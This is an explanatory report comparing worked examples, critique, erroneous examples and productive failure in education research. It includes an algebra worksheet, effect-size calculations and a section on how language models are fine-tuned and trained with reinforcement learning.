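# Critique or Worked Examples: What Education Research Shows and What It Implies for Training Language Models

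## What is being compared and how learning is measured

When a student cannot yet solve a kind of problem, a teacher can show them a correct solution, or let them make a mistake and then explain what went wrong. Psychologists and education researchers have run experiments on both methods for more than fifty years. People who train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face what looks like a similar choice. They can give a model correct answers to imitate, or comments on the answers it has produced.

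### One equation, four ways

*How can cognitive science research help improve education?* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2020) includes an algebra worksheet with two correct solutions to the equation 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8, attributed to two fictitious students, Mandy and Erica. The third column below is an invented wrong solution by "Tom", who multiplies the y in each bracket but forgets to multiply the 1.

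| Mandy | Erica | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 | 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 | 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 3 + 8 | 2(y + 1) = 8 | 5y + 1 = 3y + 1 + 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 11 | y + 1 = 4 | 5y + 1 = 3y + 9 |
| 2y + 5 = 11 | y = 3 | 2y + 1 = 9 |
| 2y = 6 | | 2y = 8 |
| y = 3 | | y = 4 |

Mandy's column on its own is a *worked example*, a problem with a full, correct, step-by-step solution for the learner to study. Tom's column is an *erroneous example* if a teacher hands it out on purpose and asks the class to find, explain or fix the mistake.

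Suppose that Tom is a real student and the column is his homework. His teacher writes underneath: "The 5 multiplies everything in the bracket, so it multiplies the 1 as well. Same with the 3." That note is a *critique*, a comment on what is wrong with a particular attempt and why, with or without a correction. In a critique the teacher explains the student's own mistake, whereas in an erroneous example the student explains a mistake made by someone else.

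Mandy's and Erica's solutions, side by side, are *contrasting cases*, which are two or more cases shown together so that the difference between them stands out. Here the difference is that Erica treats (y + 1) as a single object and subtracts three of them from both sides, which saves her two lines. (Mandy's and Tom's solutions would also make a pair, in which the brackets would stand out.) Learners using the worksheet are then asked why the two students got the same answer by different routes. A *self-explanation* is a learner's own account of why a step is right or wrong, and researchers add prompts for self-explanation to all of these formats.

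Researchers hold roughly three positions on which format works best. Some favor worked examples, including Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. They hold that learners gain most from correct solutions, and usually explain this by cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited working memory. Others favor learning from errors, including Zhang and Fiorella (2022) in *An integrated model of learning from errors* and Metcalfe and colleagues (2024). They hold that making a mistake prepares a learner for the correction that follows, and some recommend *productive failure*, in which learners try a problem they cannot yet solve before the teacher shows them the solution. A third group, including Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, favors comparison and holds that learners notice what matters in a solution when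 they see it next to another one.

### What a critique gives away

After his first step, Tom follows a sound procedure of collecting terms, subtracting and dividing. He lacked only the line 5y + 5 = 3y + 3 + 8, which the note nearly gives him. Once he has read the note, he can write out Mandy's whole solution. If he then scores higher on next week's test than a classmate who got no note, nobody can tell whether he gained from hearing what was wrong or from getting the correct solution.

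The main difficulty in comparing critique with worked examples is that a critique usually contains part or all of the correct solution. Many studies that set out to compare the two are therefore comparing examples alone with examples plus something else.

If the teacher had said only "Wrong", Tom would have learned just that y is not 4. "Check your first step" would have shown him where the mistake was, "You forgot to multiply the 1" would have explained it, and writing out the correct line would have fixed it. Researchers call this dimension *feedback specificity*, meaning how precisely feedback identifies where an error is, why it is an error and what to do instead. More specific feedback also reveals more of the solution, so when it beats vague feedback in an experiment, the benefit may again come from seeing more of the solution.

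The field's terminology makes critique and worked examples hard to separate. In her review *Focus on Formative Feedback* (2008), Shute writes that elaborated feedback, which goes beyond marking an answer right or wrong, "usually addresses the correct answer", and she lists worked examples as one form of it. In *The Power of Feedback* (2007), Hattie and Timperley place feedback and instruction on a continuum. Quoting the psychologist Raymond Kulhavy, they write that a correction with enough review "takes on the forms of new instruction".

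Some experiments have tested the parts of feedback separately. In *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) taught 258 people twenty words of Luganda, an African language. After each answer on the practice tests, some participants saw "correct" or "incorrect", some saw the correct translation, and others saw nothing. Only those who saw the translation improved from one practice test to the next. After a wrong answer, seeing the translation increased recall a week later by 494% compared with no feedback, while seeing only "incorrect" had no detectable benefit. So for vocabulary, the benefit came from seeing the correct answer. This is weak evidence about algebra, because a word pair has no steps and leaves little for a critique to explain.

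Telling students only whether an answer is right or wrong can also reveal part of the solution. In *Using verification feedback to correct errors made on a multiple-choice test*, Marsh, Lozito and colleagues (2012) gave 48 students multiple-choice questions and later asked the same questions without the options. Students corrected 53% of their errors if they had seen the right answer, 28% if they had seen only "incorrect", and 8% if they had seen nothing. "Incorrect" helps here because it rules out an option, and if there are only two options, that identifies the answer. Some students were allowed to choose again immediately, and they got 96% right on questions with two options, 65% with three and 50% with four.

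To isolate the value of a critique, an experimenter would need four groups of students like Tom. One gets nothing, one gets Mandy's solution, one gets a note about the mistake that leaves out the correct line, and one gets both the note and the solution. The critique adds the difference in learning between the group with both and the group with only the solution. Few studies have all four groups, but some come close to making this comparison. Shute describes three algebra studies from 1989 in which human tutors either addressed each student's specific errors or just retaught the correct procedure. Both methods beat no tutoring, and addressing the errors did no better than reteaching. Zhao and Acosta-Tello (2016), in *The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Students' Learning of Equation Solving*, compared a mix of incorrect and correct examples with two correct ones, so both groups saw correct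 solutions. They report better conceptual understanding from the mix. The two results differ, and so do the materials. The tutors worked on students' own errors, while Zhao and Acosta-Tello's students studied prepared errors.

### How researchers measure learning

The standard way to compare teaching methods is to assign students to them at random. In *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, Barbieri and Silla (2023) reanalysed an experiment with 206 students, mostly eighth graders, in eleven algebra classes. Students were assigned at random within each class, so having a better teacher could not give one format an advantage. One of the equations in the experiment was x² + 8x − 48 = 0, which factors into (x + 12)(x − 4) = 0.

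- One group saw a fictitious student, Himanshu, factor it correctly, and explained why he used 12 and −4.
- Another group saw him use 24 and −2, and explained why he couldn't.
- A third group saw the correct solution and explained why 24 and −2 would not have worked.
- The control group solved extra problems and saw no examples.

Students in the third group saw the same correct solution as those in the first, and only the question they were asked about it was different, so any gap between the two groups would come from thinking about the mistake.

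All the students took the same test before and after the worksheets. On questions about features of equations, such as what a coefficient does, all three example groups beat the control group by similar margins. On solving equations, only the students who had seen Himanshu's mistake beat the control group, but they did not differ reliably from the other two example groups. With a pretest, researchers can check that the groups started out alike and look at beginners and stronger students separately. Looking at them separately matters because of *expertise reversal*, the finding that help that benefits novices stops helping more advanced learners, or hinders them.

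About a quarter of the final tests in this experiment were missing, at similar rates in every group. Missing tests can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable, for instance if struggling students in one group miss the test. Reviewers at the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education service that grades education studies, check the outcome measure, the assignment, changes in who remains in the sample, and whether the groups were equivalent at the start (*Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0*, 2022). They gave an earlier algebra trial of worked examples a pass "with reservations" because too many students had dropped out.

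The timing of the test also matters. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, which is what a learner can do during practice or right after it, from learning, which is what lasts. It describes a ladder-climbing experiment in which people who got plenty of rest climbed more rungs during training than people who got little, but the tired group had caught up by a later test. A gap also shrank over time in the multiple-choice experiment by Marsh and colleagues. Minutes after the first test, students answered 70% of the questions correctly if they had seen the answers and 40% if they had received no feedback. Two days later, the figures were 53% and 35%. An immediate test alone would have overstated the lasting benefit of seeing the answers.

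Researchers also distinguish *retention* from *transfer*. Retention is the ability to reproduce later what was taught. Transfer is success on problems that differ from those practised. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe it as the ability to apply knowledge across the situations where it is relevant. For students who have had lessons on equations like Mandy's, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues would count 3(h + 2) + 4(h + 2) = 35 as familiar and 3(2x + 3x − 4) + 5(2x + 3x − 4) = 48 as new. A student who has understood Erica's trick sees eight identical brackets that make 48 in the new equation, which a student who has only memorised her steps may miss.

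Transfer is a loose term. In one project at LearnLab, a learning-research centre in Pittsburgh, it includes both harder equations and questions with nothing to solve, such as whether 3 − 4x is the same as 4x − 3. Results on retention and transfer can also differ. In one experiment that Shute reviews, students working on verbal analogies received either general advice or the correct answer. Those given the correct answer did clearly better on retention, but the two groups did not differ significantly on transfer.

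A student who reads a critique spends longer on the problem than one who doesn't, so the extra time alone might explain any gain in learning. Pashler and colleagues controlled for this by showing one group a blank screen for five seconds, as long as other groups saw their feedback. Time can also be an outcome to measure. Shute reports a study of a computer tutor for programming in which students who had to fix each error immediately did no better on the final tests than students who chose when to fix them, but they finished the exercises fastest, which is an advantage if teaching time is limited.

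### One effect size by hand

Different tests have different scales, so researchers convert the results into an *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Suppose five students study worked examples and then score 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18 on a test. Five others solve problems instead and score 11, 13, 14, 15 and 17. The averages are 15 and 14.

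The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. In the first group the distances are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, dividing by one less than the number of students gives 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. The second group has the same spread. So

d = (15 − 14) / 2.24 ≈ 0.45.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group did better than about 67% of the second group. With groups this small, d is slightly too large on average. The statistician Larry Hedges devised a corrected version, called g, which is about 0.40 here. With a hundred students, d and g are nearly identical.

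An effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as the size of the gain. With a standard deviation of 5, the same one-point gain would be an effect of only 0.2, so a method can look powerful because the students in the class have similar scores. Ten students are also far too few to estimate the effect precisely, because the 95% confidence interval around that 0.45 runs from about −0.8 to 1.7. An average over many studies can also hide failures. Hattie and Timperley cite a large analysis of feedback studies with an average effect of 0.38, in which 32% of the individual effects were negative.

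### How language models are trained

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it, usually a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training changes these numbers. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. The rest of this report is about the training that comes afterwards.

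In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers adjust the weights to make given target text more probable. A *demonstration* is a correct output that the model is trained to reproduce, and is the closest equivalent of a worked example. Suppose the model receives the equation from the table and the target is Mandy's solution. After "5y +", the model might give the correct "5" a probability of 20% and Tom's "1" a probability of 70%. The training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the correct piece's probability, here −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. If the probability of "5" rises to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.69. The procedure does this for every piece of the target, over thousands or millions of texts.

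*Reinforcement learning* from a score needs no model solution. The language model writes its own attempts, and a checking program, or a second model that predicts human ratings, gives each one a score that doesn't show which line went wrong. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the equation and two of them end in y = 3. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. In one common version, training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

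*In-context learning* changes a model's answers through material in the prompt, without changing its weights. A user who pastes Mandy's solution above a new equation may well get a better answer, because the example is now part of the text that the model continues. Any improvement does not carry over to a new conversation without the example.

A training text can contain parts that the model only reads, as context, and parts that it is trained to produce, the *training target*. This distinction has no obvious parallel in a classroom. For example, a file might contain the equation, Tom's attempt, the teacher's note and the corrected solution, in that order. If only the solution is the target, the model is trained to correct an attempt using a note. If the note is the target, the model is trained to write critiques. If everything after the equation is the target, training also makes Tom's "5y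 + 1" more probable, which is presumably unintended.

When the solution alone is the target, another problem is that the model has practised solving the equation with the note in view, but a user who types in an equation supplies no note. One remedy is *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, or of itself when given extra information. The developers have the model write a solution with Tom's attempt and the note as context, then delete both and train the model to produce that solution from the equation alone. The target often includes a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The resulting training text looks a lot like Mandy's column, however much the critique contributed to it.

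## The case for worked examples

Advocates of worked examples start from the observation that beginners who don't know how to solve a problem search for a solution. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), the educational psychologists Sweller and Cooper argued that this search interferes with learning, and that students would do better to spend some of the time reading solutions. Many prominent educators of the period preferred practice. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in their review *Learning from Examples*, quote one who wrote in 1959 that the best method was to give children "lots of problems to solve".

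### Search and working memory

Suppose a student has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. An experienced student sees that c divides the whole left side, multiplies both sides by c, and then subtracts b. A beginner compares the equation with the goal of having a on its own, notices that b is in the way, and subtracts b from both sides. This gives (a + b)/c − b = d − b, which has two b's on the left. The beginner then has to recall the original equation and try something else.

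Psychologists call this method *means-ends analysis*. You find the biggest difference between where you are and where you want to be, look for a move that reduces it, and repeat. It often works, but the student has to keep the equation, the goal, the difference and several possible moves in mind at once. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A student who eventually reaches a = cd − b may have had no attention left for the rule worth remembering, which is to clear a divisor first when it divides a whole side.

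A remembered pattern of this sort is a *schema*. It lets a person recognise a familiar type of problem and recall what to do with it. Sweller and his colleagues illustrate this with chess. Masters are better than weekend players at recalling board positions from real games, but the two groups are equally accurate (about 30%) when the pieces are placed at random. On this account, masters spend ten years or more learning to recognise tens of thousands of positions and the best moves for each, and their general problem-solving strategies are no better than anyone else's.

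Sweller later built cognitive load theory on this argument. The theory divides the load on working memory into three parts. *Intrinsic load* comes from how difficult the material is for a particular learner, *extraneous load* comes from poor presentation or from activity that doesn't help learning, and *germane load* is the effort that goes into building schemas. Searching for a solution counts as extraneous. A worked example removes the search, which frees working memory for studying the pattern.

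### The algebra experiments

Sweller and Cooper ran five experiments. In the first, students from Year 9, Year 11 and university tried to recall equations and to tell apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. The more experienced students were better at both, as one would expect if they had more patterns in memory. In the other four experiments, some students learned from worked examples and others from conventional problems. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) point out in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* that Sweller's experiments typically followed each example with a similar problem, so they compared a mixture of examples and practice with practice alone.

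In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, students got through the examples much faster than the problems, and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which held study time equal, students who had seen examples took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper.

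These large differences appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples, and the example groups had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. A student who has studied (a + b)/c = d can probably solve (p + q)/r = s, but to a beginner b/(a + c) = d is a different pattern, because the unknown is now in the denominator. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra's general rules only as a handful of specific schemas, and that the general rule may come only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

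A wider range of examples seems to help. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer (1994), in which students at a technical school either studied six geometry problems as worked examples or solved them. Half of each group got problems of one type, and the other half got a mixture of two types. The test problems required students to combine what they had learned in new ways. Students who had studied examples did better on the test overall, and variety helped them more than it helped those who had solved the problems. In cognitive load terms, variety is useful but demanding, and only the students who didn't have to search for solutions had enough mental capacity left to benefit from it.

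Cognitive load theory also predicts when worked examples should fail, so researchers can test the explanation as well as the method. Geometry textbooks often put the diagram in one place and the reasoning in another, and the reader has to match them up. Rohana Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) gave students examples laid out like this and found no benefit on any measure. Students who had only solved problems were faster on the final test. When the researchers moved the written explanations into the diagram, the examples worked better than both problem solving and the split layout. The mathematical content was the same in both layouts, so the difference is hard to explain unless matching the text to the diagram was using up working memory.

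The best-known classroom result comes from Xinming Zhu and Herbert Simon (1987). *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* (Chi and Bassok, 1988) reports that students who worked only from examples and problems covered a three-year mathematics course in two years. These students also went without the standard textbook and lectures, so the time saved can't be attributed to the examples alone.

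Critics object that students in the control groups of the early experiments had no hints and nobody to correct their mistakes, so almost any instruction might have worked better. The objection is part of a wider dispute, which Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2013) recount. After Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark attacked minimally guided teaching in 2006, defenders of inquiry learning replied that it often works because it does contain guidance. A fairer comparison for worked examples would be practice on a computer tutor. *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, a LearnLab project page, describes a tutor that chooses suitable problems, gives feedback and hints, and keeps an estimate of what the student knows. Experiments that compare worked examples with tutored practice answer the objection. In *The worked-example effect*, students whose tutor included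 examples learned about as much as those with tutored practice alone, in less time.

### Explaining the steps to oneself

Worked examples leave out the reasons for some steps. In one physics textbook example, a block hangs from three strings, and the solution treats the knot where the strings meet as the body to analyse. It doesn't explain that the knot is chosen because the three forces act on it and must cancel out there. A reader who misses this can copy the solution and still not know what to do when the next problem has no knot.

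Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-Explanations* (1989), recorded what students did about such gaps. Eight students who had never taken college physics worked through the opening chapters of the textbook over several weeks, spending 8 to 29 hours in total. They then talked aloud while studying three worked examples and solved 19 problems, 12 closely modelled on the examples and 7 from the end of the chapter. The researchers divided the students into the four who solved the most problems and the four who solved the fewest.

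| Average per student | Stronger four | Weaker four |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 82% | 46% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Comments on each example | 51 | 18 |
| Comments explaining the physics | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Explanations drawing on Newton's laws | 4.75 | 0.7 |

After reading the equation T − mg = ma for a block on a pulley, one of the weaker students said, "OK, cause the acceleration is due to gravity." One of the stronger students described it as adding the forces and checking for a remainder, which would equal mass times acceleration. Both groups had stated Newton's laws equally well before seeing the examples, so the stronger students did not simply start with a better memory of the chapter.

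Among the eight students, the number of physics explanations a student gave correlated at 0.76 with success on the problems modelled on the examples. That correlation is strikingly high, but the sample is very small, and the researchers formed the groups after seeing the scores. The stronger students also spent nearly twice as long on each example. Chi and colleagues reasonably reply that extra time can't account for such different comments, but students who explain more may be better at physics for some other reason.

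Controlled experiments give better evidence that explaining causes learning. In 1994, Chi and other colleagues asked one group of students to explain every sentence of a text on the circulatory system and another group to read the text twice. The students who explained did better on both recall and transfer, according to Matuschak's notes on *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding*. That text had no problems to solve, but Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment that used worked examples of compound interest calculations. About 15 minutes of training in self-explanation raised the amount of explaining by around two standard deviations and improved scores on transfer problems.

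Mitchell Nathan and colleagues (1994) found that training improved learning from algebra story problems but not from equations that students only had to rearrange. They attributed the difference to how little a purely procedural example gives the learner to elaborate on.

Most students explain little to themselves when left alone with a worked example. Alexander Renkl, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, found two ways of reading examples that were associated with success. Some students predicted the next step and then checked it, and others worked out which principle justified each step. The majority did neither and spent little time on the examples. Students can also draw the wrong lesson from a correct solution. Chi and Bassok cite a study by Kurt VanLehn in which some form of learning from examples could account for 85% of the systematic errors made by several thousand arithmetic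 students. A child who has only seen 52 − 31 may conclude that you always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, and will then write 52 − 37 = 25.

### Removing the steps one at a time

A teacher can make students predict the next step by leaving it out. Renkl and colleagues proposed *fading*, in which the first example is complete, the next leaves out a step, and later ones leave out more until only the problem remains. They tested this in two ninth-grade physics classes in the lowest track of the German school system. Each class worked through four tasks with three steps each. One task asked for the monthly cost of running a factory furnace day and night at 1,000 volts and 20 amperes, at 0.22 marks per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying volts by amperes gives 20 kilowatts, multiplying that by 720 hours gives 14,400 kilowatt-hours, and multiplying by the price gives 3,168 marks.

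| Task | Fading class (20 students) | Example-problem class (15 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all steps shown | all steps shown |
| 2 | last step missing | all steps missing |
| 3 | last two steps missing | all steps shown |
| 4 | all steps missing | all steps missing |

Students in both classes supplied six of the twelve steps and saw the full solution after each attempt, so the lessons differed only in how the missing steps were arranged. Two days later, the fading class scored 79% on problems of the same structure, against 62% for the other class, an effect size of about 0.65. On problems that required students to reason differently, such as working out a refrigerator's power from its yearly cost, the scores were 36% and 21%. With so few students, that second difference could easily be due to chance.

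The classes had nearly identical pretest scores, but the researchers had not assigned students to them at random, and one of the three authors taught both. Renkl and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they randomly assigned 54 psychology students to conditions for learning probability on a computer. This time they removed the first step first. Fading again improved performance on similar problems, and students in the fading group made fewer errors while learning. Based on their analysis, the researchers attributed the better scores to the fewer errors, although they did not vary the number of errors directly.

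That finding matters for the choice between examples and critique because, in both conditions, the computer showed the correct step after every attempt, so every mistake was corrected. If corrected mistakes were especially instructive, the group that made more of them should have gained something from them. In this experiment, its scores on similar problems showed no such benefit.

### The average over 55 studies

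Barbieri and her colleagues screened 8,033 abstracts for *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* and kept 43 articles, which report 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. Because most studies supplied several effects, often from the same students, the researchers used a statistical method that accounts for the overlap. The average effect was g = 0.48, which puts the average student who studied examples ahead of about 68% of those who did not. The studies covered students from elementary school to university, and examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

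Studies that used only correct examples found larger effects than studies that used incorrect ones, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. This favors Sweller's side, since a beginner looking for a mistake is searching again. But the type of example was not randomly assigned across these studies, which also differ in their students, topics, tests and control groups. And in the factoring experiment, which compared the two directly, students who saw the fictitious Himanshu's mistake did not differ reliably from those who saw a correct solution.

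The other finding is more surprising after Chi's work. Examples with self-explanation prompts had smaller effects than examples without them, and Barbieri and her colleagues conclude that adding prompts may not be worthwhile. The same caution about comparing different studies applies. Still, prompts might fail in mathematics even if self-explanation is valuable. Chi's stronger students chose when to explain, often because they had noticed that they did not understand a line, whereas a printed prompt appears whether or not the student is puzzled. Writing an answer also takes time and working memory. And much of school mathematics consists of procedures like the equations in Nathan's experiment, where training in self-explanation had no benefit either. The evidence is against adding prompts to mathematics examples by default, but it leaves open whether students learn more when they explain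 difficult steps to themselves.

### When the advantage flips

Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave some apprentices in mechanical trades a series of worked examples and others problems to solve. At first, when the apprentices knew little about the subject, those who studied examples did better on the tests and rated the mental load as lower. As the same apprentices gained experience, the examples became redundant and those who solved problems did better, an effect known as expertise reversal.

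Cognitive load theory attributes the change to the schema that an experienced apprentice already has. The example no longer saves the apprentice a search, and reading it adds extraneous load because they must process information they don't need and check it against what they already know. Practice, however, has become more useful. Atkinson and colleagues describe skill learning as a progression from copying known examples, through rules that learners can put into words, to fast, automatic performance, and only practice makes performance automatic. Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, use the same reasoning to justify fading. As the material gets easier for the learner, intrinsic load falls, which leaves room for more problem solving.

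A general ranking of teaching methods therefore depends on who is in the sample. Suppose that examples raise novices' scores by 0.5 standard deviations compared with practice and lower advanced students' scores by 0.3. In a class where 80% are novices, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34, and examples look better. In a class where 30% are novices, it is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.06, and practice looks slightly better. Sound experiments in these two classes could therefore reach opposite conclusions. The average of 0.48 in the mathematics meta-analysis would also shift with the share of beginners in its 55 studies.

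It is not clear how soon the advantage reverses in ordinary schooling. Barbieri and her colleagues also found a medium effect in the studies where students used examples for practice. Those students had already had some teaching, so examples should have helped them less if the reversal happened quickly. Perhaps most students are still novices after a few lessons, and the reversal mainly affects people who have become fluent.

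A recent experiment suggests that the format of an example can also be matched to the learner. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied 155 computer science undergraduates learning to write logic proofs on a computer tutor. Between problems, the students received one of three kinds of example. Some clicked through complete proofs, some filled in missing parts with the help of hints, and some had to find and fix errors that experts had planted. On a final test of six problems, the students who filled in gaps or fixed errors did better than those who only read the proofs. Filling in gaps helped students who started with little knowledge, and fixing errors helped those who started with more.

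Both active groups also received immediate feedback on their work, which may explain some of their lead over the readers. The split by prior knowledge is what cognitive load theory would predict. Tithi and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the schemas they need to spot an error, whereas advanced students can compare a faulty proof with what a sound one should look like.

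## The case for making mistakes and being corrected

A student who studies only correct solutions has little chance to make Tom's mistake. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists would have seen that as an advantage. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought teachers should keep learners from making errors, and memory researchers argued that a wrong answer competes with the right one when a person later tries to recall the right one.

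The psychologists Janet Metcalfe, Robert Bjork and Nate Kornell and the learning scientist Manu Kapur disagree, and argue that learners should often attempt a question before they can answer it. The attempt brings to mind what they already know, and failing shows them what they are missing, so they take more notice of the correction and remember it better. Metcalfe, Bjork and Kornell have tested this mostly with memory experiments, and Kapur with mathematics lessons.

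### Questions nobody can answer

People tend to get the hard questions wrong, so comparing the questions they missed with the ones they got right doesn't show how making a mistake affects learning. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, avoided this problem by asking questions nobody could answer, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?", which is about a fictional war. Participants guessed, then saw the supposed answer, the Harris Treaty. They later recalled more of these answers than people who had looked at the question and answer for the same time without guessing first. This comparison favored the guessers, because guessing took extra time. When the researchers gave the non-guessers more than twice as long to study, the two groups recalled equally many answers.

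Guessing helped when the paired words were loosely related. Participants saw *frog* and guessed which related word the researchers had in mind. About 97% of the guesses were wrong (*toad*, for instance), and the researchers discarded the few correct ones. Participants then saw the answer, *pond*. They studied other pairs without guessing, with both words on the screen for longer. Participants recalled more of the pairs they had guessed at, at the end of the session and in tests 24 hours later. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2014) point out that this is surprising, because people spent time producing an error that they could have spent studying.

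Guessing helps only if the learner then sees the answer, and for word pairs the answer has to come quickly. In *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012) gave 70 students 60 word pairs. For half of the pairs, the students guessed for 8 seconds and then saw the answer for 5 seconds. They saw the other pairs twice, for 8 seconds and then for 5. Guessing led to better recall when the second step came straight after the first, but seeing the pair twice was clearly better when about nine and a half minutes separated the two steps.

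A second experiment compared guessing with a single 5-second look at the pair. When the answer was delayed, guessing first was no better than the single look. Students also often repeated their first guess on the final test, which is the interference that earlier psychologists had worried about. In a third experiment, the students saw *pond* on the final test and had to recall *frog*, so *toad* was less likely to interfere. In that direction, guessing helped even when the answer was delayed.

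The delay seems to matter less with longer texts. *The pretesting effect* (Richland, Kornell and Kao, 2009) describes five experiments in which some people answered questions about an essay on vision before reading it, while others got extra reading time. Both groups saw the tested concepts emphasised, for example in italics or bold type, so the questions were not the only guide to what to focus on. The people who answered the questions first were almost always wrong, but they remembered those facts much better, even though the answers came minutes later.

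### Being sure and being wrong

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, asked people questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct answers and tested them again. Participants were most likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, an effect psychologists call *hypercorrection*. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected the opposite, because if wrong answers compete with right ones, the errors people are most sure of should be the hardest to correct. But when both the old error and the correct answer came to mind on the second test, participants nearly always knew which was right.

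The effect is modest. *Memory and truth*, a 2019 paper, reports an experiment in which the average correlation (gamma) between confidence in an error and its later correction was 0.26. Excluding ties, this means that if we compare an error a person later corrected with one they did not, the person had been more confident in the corrected error about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

One common explanation is that people may be surprised to learn they were wrong and pay more attention to the answer. Another is that they may be confident about subjects they know well, where the right answer is already half familiar. *Memory and truth* included another condition in which people who made errors were given "correct" answers that were themselves false. People again learned these better after confident errors, with a gamma of 0.40. People are less likely to half know a false answer,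 so this result favors surprise. But if surprise were the cause, confidence should also have helped people learn a false answer after they had answered correctly, and it made no reliable difference. Only 16 people provided data for that comparison, so it is weak evidence.

Hypercorrection may also be limited to questions students have already seen. Nebel, in *Confident and Wrong*, describes a study by Corral and Carpenter (2022) in which students on a university course took a pretest, rated their confidence and saw each correct answer immediately. When they retook the same test straight away, they corrected their confident errors most often. On a test at the end of the course, which had some different questions, confident errors no longer had an advantage. The teaching in between might have explained this, so the researchers repeated the study with the new questions directly after the pretest,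 and again found no advantage. Nebel concludes that students can apply what they learn from being corrected to new questions. That may well be right, but their initial confidence does not seem to have helped them do so.

### Why a wrong guess might help

Zhang and Fiorella distinguish between searching for an answer and then seeing it. Searching for a partner for *frog* activates a network of related words, probably including *pond*. If *pond* then appears while the network is still active, the learner can link the two words easily. This would explain why the benefit of guessing disappears when the answer comes several minutes later, and why guessing improves recall of related word pairs but not of unrelated ones, since nothing the learner knows connects the words in an unrelated pair.

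Guessing can also make people curious about the answer, so they pay closer attention to it, even if they know nothing about the subject. People who guess the meanings of nouns in Euskara, the Basque language, are almost always wrong, but guessing helps them recognise the correct meanings later. It helps them less with matching each meaning to its word. Some researchers add that people also remember guessing and being corrected. A person who remembers saying *toad* and being told *pond* has another way to recall *pond*.

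All of these explanations depend on the learner receiving a correction, and telling the Luganda learners only that an answer was "incorrect" was not enough. Zhang and Fiorella consider outside feedback necessary because students can't learn from errors they don't know they have made.

In the guessing experiments, however, the correction consisted only of the right answer. Nobody explained why *toad* was wrong, and there would have been little to explain. The memory research therefore supports letting people try first and then showing them the solution, but it is not evidence that critiquing their attempt as well adds any benefit.

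### A lesson that starts with failure

Productive failure applies the same order to whole lessons. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a generation phase, in which students attack a new problem with whatever they already know, and a consolidation phase, in which the teacher compares their attempts and teaches the standard solution. In a lesson introducing the standard deviation, students see how many goals three football strikers scored in each of 20 seasons and have to invent a formula that shows which player is the most consistent. Kapur gave all three players the same average and range, so the first measures that most people would think of can't tell them apart.

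| | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Worst and best season | 9 and 19 | 9 and 19 | 9 and 19 |
| Average change from one season to the next | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Suppose a group of students tries the average change from one season to the next. This is a sensible idea, and with it they correctly pick Backhand. But it makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right, although Arwen's totals stay closer to 14. Arwen tends to alternate between good and bad seasons, and the same 20 totals in a different order would give a different result. Students who have noticed this are well placed to understand why the standard deviation uses each season's distance from the average, which doesn't depend on the order.

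The teacher gives no feedback during the first phase, so the problem has to let students see for themselves that a measure isn't working. Kapur and Roll also want problems that students can approach in several ways, with little calculation and room for partial progress. Teachers should tell students that they can expect some frustration and that any answer they can explain is a good one.

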